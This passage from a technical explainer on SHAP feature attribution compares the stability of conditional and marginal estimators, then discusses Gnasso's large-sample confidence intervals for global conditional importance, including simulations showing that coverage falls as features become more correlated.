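|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | conditional | 85.7% | 5.2% |
| FT-Transformer | marginal | 73.8% | 7.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | conditional | 82.2% | 5.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron | marginal | 80.1% | 9.0% |

The set of top three features was identical in 83.9% of comparisons for conditional SHAP and 77.0% for marginal SHAP, averaged over the two networks. Hwang and colleagues caution that this compares two estimators under their own settings and does not isolate the effect of conditioning.

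Each marginal run used a random 100 of the 313 training rows, while the conditional runs used the tree method with all 313 rows and 1,000 samples. In Hwang and colleagues' other experiments on this dataset, disagreement between marginal runs fell to almost zero when they used all the training rows. The lower figure for marginal SHAP is therefore probably due to the random choice of 100 rows. The reason the conditional runs disagreed is less clear. In *shapr*, the tree method uses every row in a leaf when the number of samples exceeds the number of rows in that leaf, which would always happen here because there are only 313 training rows. If the experiment used the same rule, the variation must have come from another step, such as fitting the trees.

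Scores can also agree between runs and still be wrong. An estimator that puts the correlation at 0.6 instead of 0.9 can return scores of 0.70 and 0.30 every time. Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern in marginal SHAP when they replaced the background data with 100 cluster centres. The scores barely changed between runs, but on a credit dataset they were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-data scores as scores computed with random rows.

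### Confidence intervals for global importance

Confidence intervals can indicate how much the scores would vary with a different 313 patients, which repeating the explanation on the same patients cannot show. In September 2026, Gnasso derived such intervals for a global version of conditional SHAP, which describes a feature's importance over the whole population instead of in one prediction. According to Gnasso, no earlier method combined conditional averages with valid large-sample intervals.

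The global version replaces v(S) with the average squared error of v(S) as a forecast of the model's output, with a minus sign:

V(S) = −E[ (f(X) − v(S))² ]

The Shapley values of V measure how much each feature reduces this error. They are never negative, and they add up to the variance of the model's output. For f = x1, they are 1 − c²/2 for x1 and c²/2 for x2, or 0.595 and 0.405 when c = 0.9. A feature that the model doesn't use can therefore have an interval well above zero, which is the intended behavior of conditional SHAP.

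Global importance is easier to estimate than a single explanation because errors in v affect it only through their squares. If an analyst uses 0.6 instead of 0.9 for c but measures the squared errors on real data, the global importances come out as 0.64 and 0.36. Each is off by 0.045, while the individual scores at (1, 1) are off by 0.15. Halving the error in c would divide the error in global importance by four.

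Gnasso's method divides the data into three parts and estimates the joint distribution for each part from the other two. For each row, it calculates how much each feature reduces the squared error, averaged over 30 random orderings of the features. The mean over all rows is the estimated importance, and the spread between rows gives the standard error. Random noise in v(S) would inflate the squared errors, so the method estimates v(S) twice from separate samples and multiplies the two differences from f(x) instead of squaring one.

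The proof that the 95% intervals are correct in large samples assumes continuous features whose density stays above a positive minimum on a bounded range. It also requires the errors in the estimates of the model and of the joint distribution to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of rows n grows. Gnasso assumes this rate and does not derive it for the flexible estimators one would want to use. The theory does not hold when the importance is exactly zero, although in a simulation the test still gave false positives only 5% of the time.

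With 500 rows and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of simulations. This confirms that the method works, but conditional and marginal SHAP are the same when features are independent. In the harder test, two of the five features were correlated.

| Correlation between x1 and x2 | Coverage for x1 | Coverage for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
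| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

Coverage got worse with more data. In a separate run at a correlation of 0.9, coverage for x1 fell from 76% with 500 rows to 62% with 1,000 and 46% with 2,000. The estimates were right on average, and their spread between simulations stayed near 0.5. But the reported standard error shrank from 0.29 to 0.15, so the intervals narrowed and missed the true value more often.

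Gnasso recommends scoring correlated features as a group, or using a bootstrap standard error, once correlations reach about 0.9. The results suggest doing this at lower correlations, since coverage for x2 had already fallen to 78% at a correlation of 0.6. In another simulation, with a correlation of 0.8, coverage was 77% for x1 and 70% for x2.

A wrong assumption about the joint distribution also reduced coverage. When two features were most strongly related at low values and the method used a Gaussian copula, the intervals contained the true value 80% and 88% of the time. Gnasso proves an upper bound on the resulting bias that depends on how far the assumed distribution is from the true one, but nobody knows that distance for real data.

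Gnasso then applied the Gaussian copula version to house prices in California and found all eight features significant. Four of them (a district's total rooms, total bedrooms, population and households) rise with the district's size. The simulated intervals were too narrow under these conditions, so the significance of the individual features is somewhat doubtful.
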